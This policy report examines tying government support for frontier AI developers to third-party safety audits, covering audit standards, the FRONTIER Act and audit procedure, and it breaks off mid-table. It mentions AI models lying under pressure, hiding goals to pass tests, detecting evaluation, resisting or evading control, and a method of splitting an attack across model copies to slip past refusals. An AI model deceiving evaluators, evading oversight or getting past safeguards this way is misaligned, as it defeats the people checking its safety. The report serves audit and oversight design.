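# Third-party safety audits of frontier AI developers as a condition of government support

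## The proposal and its terms

In a third-party safety audit, an independent body with access to an AI developer's private systems and records examines whether the developer's safety claims are true and its precautions are good enough. Governments already provide land, loans, contracts and much else to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Under the proposal, a developer would receive or keep public help only if it passed such an audit. Help with requirements of this kind attached is called conditional support.

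A site near Piketon, in southern Ohio, shows what this would involve. The federal government owns the land, which once housed a uranium-enrichment plant. In March 2026 SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, announced a 10-gigawatt data-centre campus there. In August OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, said it would take about 8 gigawatts of the campus, working with SB Energy, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the US Department of Energy. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, listed what the companies promised in return: SB Energy would pay for grid upgrades, the cooling system would recirculate its water, and OpenAI would put $40 million into local projects and publish a yearly report on its progress. None of these promises concerns the safety of the models that OpenAI would train or run there.

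Suppose the Department had also required OpenAI to pass a safety audit before receiving federal land for the project. The Department would first have to name a standard. An auditor that OpenAI does not control would then examine the company's models, internal test results and records of safety decisions, interview staff, and write a report. Based on the report, the Department would release the land, release it on further terms, or keep it. Because OpenAI's lease runs for 20 years and its models change every few months, the Department would probably also want repeat audits and a clawback, a term that lets government recover support if the recipient breaks a condition.

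SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centres and rent them to OpenAI, so OpenAI would not be the Department's tenant. This arrangement is common. According to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), the Army picked the investment firm Carlyle and the data-centre company CyrusOne, neither of which is an AI developer, to negotiate for land at two bases. A safety condition on land would therefore have to bind the builder, for example through a clause that forbids it to rent space to a developer without a current audit.

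### What an audit is, and what it is not

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed design for such audits and is the source of much of the vocabulary. It defines a "frontier" AI system as a general-purpose system whose performance on a broad range of tests is no more than a year behind the best. A frontier developer is a company that trains such systems or significantly extends what they can do. SB Energy is not a frontier developer, and neither is a firm that sells a tutoring service built on another company's model without adding to the model's abilities. Under the one-year rule, a developer that stops improving its model drops out of the group after about a year, even though the model is as capable as before. Laws tend to define the group by computing power, revenue or spending, which officials can check more easily.

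Evaluation means measuring properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim that a training run used no more computing power than the developer reported. A third-party audit includes both. The auditor uses non-public information to systematically check the developer's claims and to judge its systems and practices against a standard.

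A hypothetical example may help distinguish an audit from related practices. A developer states that its safeguards block 95 per cent of requests for help making a biological weapon.

- A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, could show how much the model knows about pathogens. The score describes one model under one set of conditions. Nobody can work out from it whether the safeguards hold.
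- In a red-team exercise, experts try to make the system misbehave, here by tricking it past the safeguards. If they succeed, the developer has learned something definite. If they fail, the safeguards may be strong, or the experts may have had two days and no more access than an ordinary customer.
- The company's own safety report, often called a system card, would carry the 95 per cent figure. Its writers know the system from the inside, but they work for the company that wants to sell it.
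- An auditor would rerun the test on the version that customers actually use and look for results that the company left out of its report. The auditor would also find out whether employees work with an unprotected version and who can switch the safeguards off, and would then judge whether 95 per cent is enough.

That last case depends mostly on access to private information. Brundage and colleagues point out that published material rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. A developer may also keep some of its most dangerous systems for internal use, where outsiders cannot test them. Even with access, audits vary a good deal in depth, and Brundage and colleagues grade them by assurance level, meaning how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

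### The forms that support takes

Government support for AI comes in at least seven forms:

- Land. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a privately funded campus, costing more than $100 billion, on part of a federal site at Paducah, Kentucky. In November 2026 the Army offered to lease land at nine bases, as Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, reported.
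- Permits. The federal government now classes data centres as strategic infrastructure, which according to Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026) brings faster permits as well as access to federal land.
- Contracts, under which public agencies buy AI systems. Brundage and colleagues want agencies to write audit requirements into these purchases, with the strictest ones for uses such as health and defence.
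- Computing power, such as time on government machines. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* counts secure computing environments among the federal capabilities that no private company can replicate.
- Loans. The Department of Energy's *Powering America’s AI Future* lists a $26.5 billion package for two utilities, Georgia Power and Alabama Power, to add more than 16 gigawatts of generation.
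- Equity, where government buys shares in a company. The company gets capital, and the government acquires a financial interest in its success.
- Legal protection. A safe harbour shields a party that has met a stated standard, for example by limiting penalties or lawsuits. It costs the treasury little at the outset, though people who suffer harm may recover less.

Contracts, computing power and legal protection can go directly to the developer. Land often goes to builders and power loans to utilities, so the developer benefits indirectly, mainly through cheaper or earlier electricity. Some benefits are much easier to withdraw than others. An agency can let a software contract lapse at the end of the year, but it has fewer options when it has leased out land on which others own $100 billion of buildings.

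### Conditions and mandates

A developer can refuse a condition by giving up the benefit attached to it. If OpenAI refused the hypothetical audit in Ohio, it would lose the use of the federal land but could lawfully train the same models elsewhere. Under a mandate, a developer that refused an audit would be breaking the law, even if it had never wanted government support.

The government routinely attaches conditions to the use of public land. The Army considers data centre proposals only if they include a power plant, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*, reported that the developer must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails. The Air Force asks for cash or payment in kind, and at some sites for priority access to the developer's power during an outage, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Have questions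 about the solicitation for AI data centers?* Campaigners want stricter conditions. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes that companies receiving federal support for data centres should not spend it on share buybacks. The same group's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* calls for renewable power at all hours.

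An audit requirement could use the same legal device as the existing terms, which concern the site, the power supply or the rent. But an audit would examine how a company builds and guards its models, and much of that work happens in other buildings.

*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a briefing by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a July 2026 Senate proposal that would create the first federal mandate for access to frontier models before release. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has relied on voluntary agreements. A developer can turn down such an agreement without giving up any benefit, so CAISI has had less leverage than an agency that can withhold one.

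The main weakness of a condition is that a developer that expects to fail the audit can choose not to apply. Brundage and colleagues worry about partial participation in any auditing scheme, because responsible companies then bear the burden while the public stays exposed to the least careful ones. The distinction between a condition and a mandate can also be unclear in practice. If government controlled every site with enough electricity, a developer that declined its terms would have to leave the frontier, so the condition would amount to a mandate. Conversely, if the fine for ignoring a mandate is smaller than the profit from doing so, developers can pay the fine and treat compliance as optional.

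### The argument in five premises

In June 2026 OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules, which includes third-party audits and a "procurement gate" on sales to government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the plan looks like a list of obligations but depends on prerequisites that OpenAI did not state. The same objection applies to conditional support generally, so it is worth writing the prerequisites down:

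1. Developers want the support enough to change their behaviour for it.
2. There is a standard worth meeting.
3. An audit can tell who meets it.
4. Auditors will report truthfully.
5. Government will refuse support after a failure.

If all five hold, tying support to audits should make frontier developers safer than they would otherwise be. None of them is secure.

Whether a developer accepts an audit depends on how much better the public offer is than its next best one, and in Ohio the gap may be small. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing* (2026) describes a campus on both private and federal land. Forster found that SB Energy's permit applications cover a little over 1,000 acres of private land, which it already holds options to buy, and that the first buildings may not be on the federal site. Private finance is also available. ConstructConnect,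 citing Reuters, put NVIDIA's guarantee for the lease at up to $105 billion. A developer in that position could refuse an audit and lose little, so the audit would reach only companies that expected to pass. But federal sites can come with things that are hard to buy, such as Paducah's existing transmission lines, water and fibre connections. A developer short of power might value those far more than the land.

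Doubts about the standard are more basic. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for federal AI rules, argues that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Without an outside standard, an auditor can only hold a company to the company's own rules, so a developer could pass by promising less.

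The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and finds little agreement about which risks matter most. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, concede that methods that could rule out serious deception by the audited company are not yet feasible, and that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks. If audits cannot distinguish safer developers from less safe ones, government will allocate land more or less at random with respect to safety.

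An auditor may also find a problem and not report it. Developers today can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that an independent private market for such work does not yet exist, so there are few firms with a reputation to lose. The danger is a false pass, where a developer that does not meet the standard gets a favourable result. This is arguably worse than no audit, because officials and customers may trust the result and become less careful.

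Finally, an official who turns away a developer after a bad audit gives up rent, jobs and progress toward a declared national goal. The Army hopes to "maximize [its] financial return" from 50-year leases, DefenseScoop reported. Energy Secretary Chris Wright presented the Paducah project as a way to create jobs and help the United States win the AI race. If developers expect officials to support them anyway, they have no reason to fear a bad audit.

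Simple arithmetic shows how these weaknesses combine. Let B be the extra value of the public offer over the best alternative, and K the cost of meeting the standard. Let d be the chance that an audit detects a shortfall, r the chance that the auditor reports it, and f the chance that government then refuses support. A developer that falls short, and cares only about money, will improve if

d × r × f × B > K.

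If an offer is worth an extra $1 billion and each of the three chances is 80 per cent, their product is 0.512, so the developer would spend up to $512 million to comply. If the chance of refusal falls to 10 per cent, that figure drops to $64 million. If B is zero, the developer would spend nothing to comply, even if the audit were perfect. The second premise is not in the formula because it concerns whether the money spent on K improves safety.

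Developers sometimes fix problems that outsiders find even without a threat, a benefit the formula leaves out. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the British and American government institutes found safety problems before release and the developers then addressed them. If the threat to refuse support were weak, the condition would lose its leverage, but the audit could still be useful.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

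A hands-off approach lost support because frontier models improved so quickly. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, three states had passed laws on safety frameworks, which are developers' written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks. The paper also reports that federal officials were regularly blocking the release of frontier models without specifying their criteria. By September, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a growing number of policymakers, industry leaders and advocates wanted independent assessment, though they disagreed about its form.

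Over the same months, federal agencies were offering large amounts of land for data centres, and the terms they announced dealt mostly with power, money and jobs. Some of these leases will run for half a century. A government has much more leverage to ask for a safety condition before it signs such a lease than after.

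## What an audit should judge a developer against

Before a government puts a safety condition into a lease, it has to decide what a developer must do to pass. It could hold the developer to the developer's own safety framework. It could use a standard published by a technical body or government agency. Or it could ask an assessor to judge whether the risk that remains after precautions is acceptable.

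A compliance audit checks only whether the developer followed its own framework, while an adequacy assessment checks whether the framework and safeguards are enough to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) draws the same distinction and notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission compliance reviews. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the two jobs to grading an essay. A professor can quickly see whether the student answered the question, but needs much longer to judge whether the argument is sound.

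The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit. The very largest would also need an adequacy assessment from an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that government licenses for this work.

### The developer's own framework

A developer's framework is the easiest standard to use because it already exists and fits the company's systems, but its drawback is that the company wrote it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would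 have scored 51 per cent.

These scores measure written commitments, so a company that takes precautions without writing them down would score badly. This limits their use for ranking companies by safety, but it matters less here because a compliance auditor can only enforce written commitments.

Many of the commitments developers have put in writing are hard to enforce. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Such wording gives an auditor little basis for finding a breach. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance, meaning the highest probability and severity of harm they will accept. Homewood and colleagues add that some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. If one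 developer relaxed its precautions, others could follow without breaking their own rules.

A developer can comply with its own safety limit even when that limit is inadequate, as xAI's limit for its Grok models shows. xAI (2025) said it would accept the risk of losing control of a model if the model's dishonesty rate was below 50% on a benchmark called MASK. MASK compares the answer a model gives when asked neutrally with the answer it gives under pressure to say something particular. In one test, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. MASK counts the model's answer as a lie if it differs from its neutral answer.

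Suppose a new model lies in 49 per cent of these tests. A compliance auditor would rerun the benchmark, confirm the figure and pass the company. An adequacy assessor would ask what the figure has to do with the risk of losing control of a model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of an earlier version with the same limit, argues that the two are almost unrelated. MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to. A more worrying model would have goals of its own and behave well in tests so that the company would release it. That model could score zero on MASK. The limit is also looser than it looks, because evasions and refusals do not count as lies. Grok 2, for example, lied in 63 per cent of tests but was honest in only 14 per cent.

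The assessor might still conclude that the new model poses little danger if it lacks the skills to do serious harm. But the framework should fail the audit, because xAI could use it to approve a far more capable model on the same evidence.

A compliance audit would have been of some use at xAI. In August 2025, a week after publishing the earlier version of its framework, the company released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The framework made no exception for either reason, so a competent auditor would have reported a breach.

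The next framework, xAI (2026), drops the numerical limit. After tests, risk modelling and review, the company now proceeds if it determines that the risks are "acceptable". A model with the same 71.9 per cent could therefore pass a compliance audit without being any safer, provided that xAI followed the process and recorded a favourable decision.

### Standards that others have published

With a published standard, a developer can no longer lower the bar for itself, and every applicant for public land faces the same test. Standards do exist for parts of the job. xAI refers to five:

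- The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is voluntary guidance on how to organise work on risk.
- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.
- NIST 800-171, a set of security controls for protecting sensitive information.
- SOC 2, a type of report in which an outside examiner reviews a company's security controls.
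- The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

An agency could write the two security standards into a lease now. An auditor can check whether a company encrypts its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and which employees can access them. But none of the five states how dangerous a model may be. A company can have an orderly process for managing risk and still use it to approve a dangerous model. The European code directly addresses severe risks, but xAI uses the code's terminology while still deciding for itself which risks are acceptable.

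There is still no standard for the models themselves, and developing one may take years. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues described standards for outside assessment as nascent but evolving rapidly. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, June 2026), Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who helped develop the idea of IVOs, wrote that "the tests don't exist yet." She added that nobody can say when a company has tested enough to call a system safe.

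The FRONTIER Act would start to fill the gap by giving a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which the official would then review every year. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists what else this official would have to write, including minimum requirements for IVO assessments and criteria for deciding when a model or a framework has changed enough to matter. Developers would still choose their own risk thresholds unless the regulations go further, because the bill requires a framework to identify the thresholds that the developer uses.

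King thinks Congress would be making a mistake if it put detailed technical standards into the law, because criteria that suit today's models will soon be wrong or irrelevant. The bill, for example, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials could raise that number but not lower it. If better methods let a developer build an equally capable model with less computing, the law might not cover it. A 20-year lease that names a benchmark from 2026 would have the same problem. A better lease would name an agency and require whatever standard that agency maintains at the time.

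The bill would let IVOs decide much of how developers are measured. Each applicant for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate. Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, praises the bill for setting "one public standard", which is adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Under that standard, two IVOs could still test the same developer in different ways and disagree. Letting IVOs choose their methods would help those methods improve, but it would also make it hard for an agency to compare two bidders for one site if each had passed a different IVO's audit.

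### When the remaining risk is acceptable

No set of precautions removes every risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in safety-critical engineering, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The FRONTIER Act would set a legal test for that decision, based on two definitions.

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

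- gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

California's law, which xAI quotes in its 2025 framework, uses the same numbers. It covers "expert-level assistance" with weapons, whereas the federal bill would cover any help that is not publicly available and would also include cyber weapons.

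The definition excludes some large harms. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate homes, the deaths would not count because they did not occur in a single incident. If a cyberattack cut $5 billion from a company's market value but did little other damage, the loss would not count either, because the bill excludes falls in the value of equity. The bill also does not set a probability above which a risk becomes "material".

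The second definition covers "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning mitigation that ensures the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, describes this as the benchmark for an IVO's assessment.

The natural way to apply it is to compare expected values. Let V be the value of a model's benefits in a year, p the chance that it causes a disaster in that year, and L the loss if it does. The model passes if

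V > p × L.

A hypothetical model speeds up medical research and much else, with benefits worth $500 billion a year, but has a small chance of helping someone start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. At $10 million per life, a round figure close to those US agencies use, the loss would be $100 trillion. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model easily passes a cost-benefit test, even with an expected 10,000 deaths a year. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $1 trillion and the model fails. The break-even point is 1 in 200. Assessors have no record of such disasters that would let them tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100, so the result would rest largely on a guess.

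The choice of baseline could also reverse the result. If a much safer rival model already provides 95 per cent of the same benefits, the new model adds only $25 billion in benefits, less than its expected loss of $100 billion. The bill refers to the model's anticipated benefits but does not specify whether to subtract benefits that people could get elsewhere.

Read literally, the test also doesn't require a developer to add cheap safeguards if its model passes without them. Suppose a $1 billion filter would cut the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, averting $50 billion of expected loss. Any sensible risk owner would buy the filter, but the developer could pass without it. The test also lets a developer leave more avoidable risk in place when its model is more valuable.

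The alternative is a fixed ceiling. Stelling and colleagues want developers to state a maximum probability and severity of harm, then translate that limit into pairs of measurable thresholds. If a model reaches a certain score on a dangerous task, its safeguards must reach a certain strength. A fixed ceiling is harder to evade because a developer cannot raise it by forecasting larger benefits. But it can block a model that would save far more lives than it endangers. For the hypothetical model above, a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would mean delaying $500 billion a year of benefits, including saved lives, until the safeguards improved.

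It is unclear who is competent to weigh the two sides, because the developer knows the most about the model but profits from releasing it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill leaves companies to do the cost-benefit analysis on their own high-risk models. An IVO would review the result, but the developer would still make the initial decision to release.

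An IVO would have less reason to favour release. But the bill requires technical qualifications of an IVO's staff, and provides for expert panels to advise on particular catastrophic risks. Neither would equip an IVO to estimate a model's value to medicine or the economy. A private firm also has no mandate to decide how much pandemic risk the public should bear.

Government has that mandate. Hadfield explained that under the earlier draft of the bill, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would have set the level of acceptable risk together with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* suggests that CAISI could go further and decide whether each model is safe to release. Officials have their own interests, particularly if they have promised to win an AI race. Still, the most defensible arrangement is probably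 for government to set a public ceiling on risk and for auditors to estimate whether a developer is below it, so that auditors don't have to weigh the benefits.

### Which risks to include

A standard also needs a scope. Brundage and colleagues propose four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development or fraud.
- Unintended system behaviour, from an AI agent that permanently deletes critical files to a system that resists human control.
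- Information security, including the theft of model weights or users' data.
- Emergent social phenomena, which arise as people interact with AI systems, such as emotional dependence or the encouragement of self-harm.

They checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms. It covered everything except incidents that did not involve frontier systems, such as those with self-driving cars, and incidents that did little harm. They deliberately leave out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Their comparison with existing rules shows that the fourth category has the weakest coverage:

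| Risk category | Company policies | California and New York laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Unintended system behaviour | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Information security | Full | Full | Full |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partial | None | Partial |

### Why the whole company matters

An auditor must also decide how much of the company to examine. Brundage and colleagues argue for examining the whole company: its models and the systems around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. An audit of one part can be correct about that part and still give a false picture of the company's risk. They describe four ways this happens.

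The model an auditor tests may not be representative of the developer's other models. Developers run many models at once, including research versions, special versions for large customers and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor who tested only Grok 4 in August 2025 would have missed the 71.9 per cent dishonesty rate of xAI's coding model.

The same model can become more or less dangerous when the company changes its instructions, filters or tools. The critic of xAI's framework reported that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards at its release in July 2025. In late August it still answered a request for procedures for making the nerve agent sarin. A week later it refused, apparently because xAI had begun to filter certain words. Audits before and after that change would have reached different conclusions about nominally the same product, and a company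 can remove such a filter just as quickly.

Testing a model only in single chats can miss harm that comes from combining its answers. Suppose an auditor confirms in one chat that a model refuses to plan a break-in to a company's network. An attacker could still ask one copy to list the network's software, another to explain a known flaw and a third to write a routine maintenance script. Each answer might be harmless alone, but a program that feeds each answer into the next request could assemble the attack. Testing the model alone can also overstate the risk, because strong controls around a model with dangerous abilities may keep the overall risk low.

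A developer may secure its public service well but leave its model weights or research code exposed. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters the auditor tested. xAI claimed that its security could stop motivated non-state attackers from stealing critical model information. Within about a week of that claim, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said that an engineer had downloaded its entire code repository. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

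These errors are a strong reason for a government that supplies land or electricity to have the audit cover more than the model the public uses. The land and power would support the company's research and internal systems as well as its products, so an audit of the flagship chatbot alone would cover only part of what the government was helping to build.

### The case for a narrower audit

Some supporters of audits would limit them to catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act does. King would have the federal government focus on the most serious threats and leave the states free to regulate how people use AI. Hadfield considers catastrophic risk too serious for checks to be optional. For everyday harms, such as unreliable business software or a chatbot that steers a teenager toward self-harm, she describes voluntary schemes that states are already building.

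The best argument for this division is that only some mistakes can be corrected after they happen. When an AI system gives bad tax advice, the customer can complain or sue, and the developer can fix the system. Society can't undo an engineered pandemic, so checks have to come beforehand. Skilled auditors are also scarce, and examining emotional dependence leaves them less time to examine weapons risks. A narrow condition is also easier to defend politically, because officials who withhold land over what a chatbot tells users about their relationships will face accusations of controlling speech.

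Supporters of a broad scope can reply that the boundary is poorly placed, because harm to thousands of people, one at a time, can exceed the harm in a single incident with 51 victims. Smaller failures also warn of larger ones, a lesson Brundage and colleagues draw from aviation, where near-misses often come before accidents. An auditor who ignores an agent that deletes a customer's files may miss the weakness that later lets an agent damage a power grid. A fixed list of catastrophes also leaves out risks that nobody has yet identified. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies score near zero on commitments to look for such risks, and an audit confined to known risks would give them little reason to start looking.

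An audit can cover few risks and still cover the whole company, so the disagreement is smaller than it appears. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would consider only catastrophic risk, but would examine governance, monitoring and internal use as well as released models. That scope is a reasonable core for any condition on public support, with additions that depend on what the developer receives. An audit required for a data centre lease could cover only catastrophic risk, including attacks made possible by stolen weights. A health agency that buys a chatbot for patients would also need to know how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice and whether vulnerable people come to depend on it.

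## How an audit is carried out and how much confidence it gives

After an agency chooses a standard and a scope, someone still has to find out what happened inside the company, which holds nearly all the evidence. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier auditing as they define it did not yet exist. They borrow much of their proposed procedure from finance, information security and other fields where audits are routine.

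Suppose a developer says it followed its release procedure for a model. The procedure requires the company to test the final version of the model for dangerous abilities, its safety team to write a risk report, a named executive to read and sign the report before launch, and the safeguards to be on when customers get access. This claim is much narrower than "the model is safe", so an auditor has a fair chance of settling it. Many claims are harder to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, an essay on the risk of losing control of AI, observes that companies do not generally make structured claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute.

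### From contract to report

The auditor and the company begin with a contract that sets out the scope, objectives and what each side must do. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that the auditor write down the questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. The contract needs precise terms. Bogen (2025) points out in *Assessing AI* that people often use "auditing", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably, and an agency that asks only for an "assessment" might get two days of red-teaming.

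A narrow scope can make an audit pointless. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. CDT warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important sources of risk or the harms that most affect people. Both mistakes can happen when the scope is set, before the audit begins. In the release example, a contract that covered only "public release" would leave out any months in which the company's own staff used the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something, and to choose their own measures.

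The contract should also specify access. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but leaves open what that means. With black-box access, an auditor sends the model questions and reads its answers, much as a customer would. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model itself, including its weights and the internal activity behind each answer. Grey-box access is somewhere in between. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access. An auditor also needs computing power, enough time, and someone at the company who answers questions promptly. If a company withholds something without good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

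Documents and logs are usually the best evidence for checking a claim about procedure. A log that a computer wrote automatically at the time is hard for staff to alter, especially if copies exist elsewhere. Meeting minutes are weaker evidence because someone chose what to include, and a memo written for the auditor is weaker still. An auditor can examine only what the company has kept. A developer that deletes its launch records after 90 days cannot produce them a year later, so an agency should require the developer to keep test logs, change histories and approvals from the day support begins.

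Some companies have an internal audit department, which checks the work of other departments. Brundage and colleagues do not consider such departments independent enough to give outsiders assurance. Internal audit reports are still good evidence of what the company knew. If internal auditors reported a missing signature in January and another was missing in June, the outside auditor has some evidence of how management treats such findings.

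Interviews help the auditor check whether staff work the way the documents describe. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) provide an interview protocol in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, along with a chart of responsibilities, a scale for grading an organisation's practices and a template for the final report. Their early trials included a public agency's housing allocation tool, a far simpler system than a frontier model, and they interviewed six experts about the method. For the release claim, an auditor would talk separately to the test engineer, the person who wrote the risk report and the executive who signed it, and ask each to describe the week before launch. If the engineer remembers being told to finish by Friday whatever the results, the auditor can use that to decide which logs to read next.

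The auditor then reruns a sample of the company's tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, outside assessors can confirm a developer's results, add independent methods and supplement its expertise. An exact rerun can only confirm that the company reported its score correctly, and if the test is badly designed, the score will be misleading both times. To check whether the conclusion is right, the auditor needs a different test and must keep the questions secret so that the developer cannot train the model on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding "canary" data, distinctive material that can later reveal whether a model was trained on the test. Assessors have already found that even a secret test can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested.

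Safeguards need to be tested separately from the model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common sequence in which developers assess capabilities first and safeguards afterwards, and an auditor can follow the same order. The auditor first tests the model with its filters off to estimate the harm it could do if they failed. Experts then try to get past the filters as persistently as a real attacker would.

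An audit is of little use if customers use a different model from the one the auditor tested. An auditor can compute a fingerprint of the tested weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the file on the company's servers. A match does not prove that the servers use that file to answer customers. Brundage and colleagues propose statistical signatures as a further check. For example, the auditor could put the same questions to the tested copy and the public service many times and see whether the answers vary in the same way. This check covers only the traffic the auditor samples, and a company may use another model for some customers or at some hours of the day.

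Before the report is final, the company reads a draft and can correct factual errors. For example, the auditor should change a finding that a signature was missing if the company produces it from another records system, but should probably refuse a request to replace "breach" with "process gap". Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the company's responses on file and, where appropriate, including them in the final record, so that readers can see what the company objected to and how the auditor replied.

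The audit report should give the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and recommended fixes. The board and relevant executives get the full version, and regulators sometimes do too. The public gets a summary, which the company may write if the auditor attests that it is fair. CDT's remaining worry, that a poor system could "do more to protect AI companies than people," applies to these summaries. A summary that names the company and reports a pass but omits the exclusions mainly advertises the company. An agency deciding whether to lease out land should insist on the full report.

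An audit report also needs a reader with the power to act on it. Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, argues that outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools, and she cites the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

### Checking the release claim

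For each of the four requirements in the example, an auditor can say in advance what evidence would count for and against the company.

| Requirement | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Test the final version | Test logs with the same model fingerprint as the launched version | Training logs showing another week of training after the tests |
| Write a risk report | A version history with a finished report before launch, covering all the tests | Failed tests in the raw logs that the report leaves out |
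| Executive reads and signs before launch | A time-stamped signature, and an executive who can explain the main findings | A signature dated after launch |
| Safeguards on at launch | Configuration logs from launch day that show the filters running for all customers | A change log showing that one large customer had no filters for two days |

The auditor may not find enough evidence to tell whether a developer followed its procedure. For example, if a required signature is missing but three people remember the executive signing, the company may have followed the procedure and kept poor records. The auditor should then report that it could not confirm the claim. An agency should decide beforehand how to treat that finding, because counting it as a pass would give developers a reason to keep fewer records.

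A case would be harder to judge if the access log showed that the executive opened a 90-page report two minutes before signing it. The signature is genuine and came before launch, but two minutes is too short to read the report. The executive may have read a printed copy or heard a briefing, so the auditor would have to ask. If the executive did neither, the company broke its procedure even though the paperwork is complete, and an auditor who checked only for a signature would miss the breach.

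### The four assurance levels

Financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which adds to the access auditors have at the level below. Their cost estimates are rough, and the forecasts date from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Readiness forecast |
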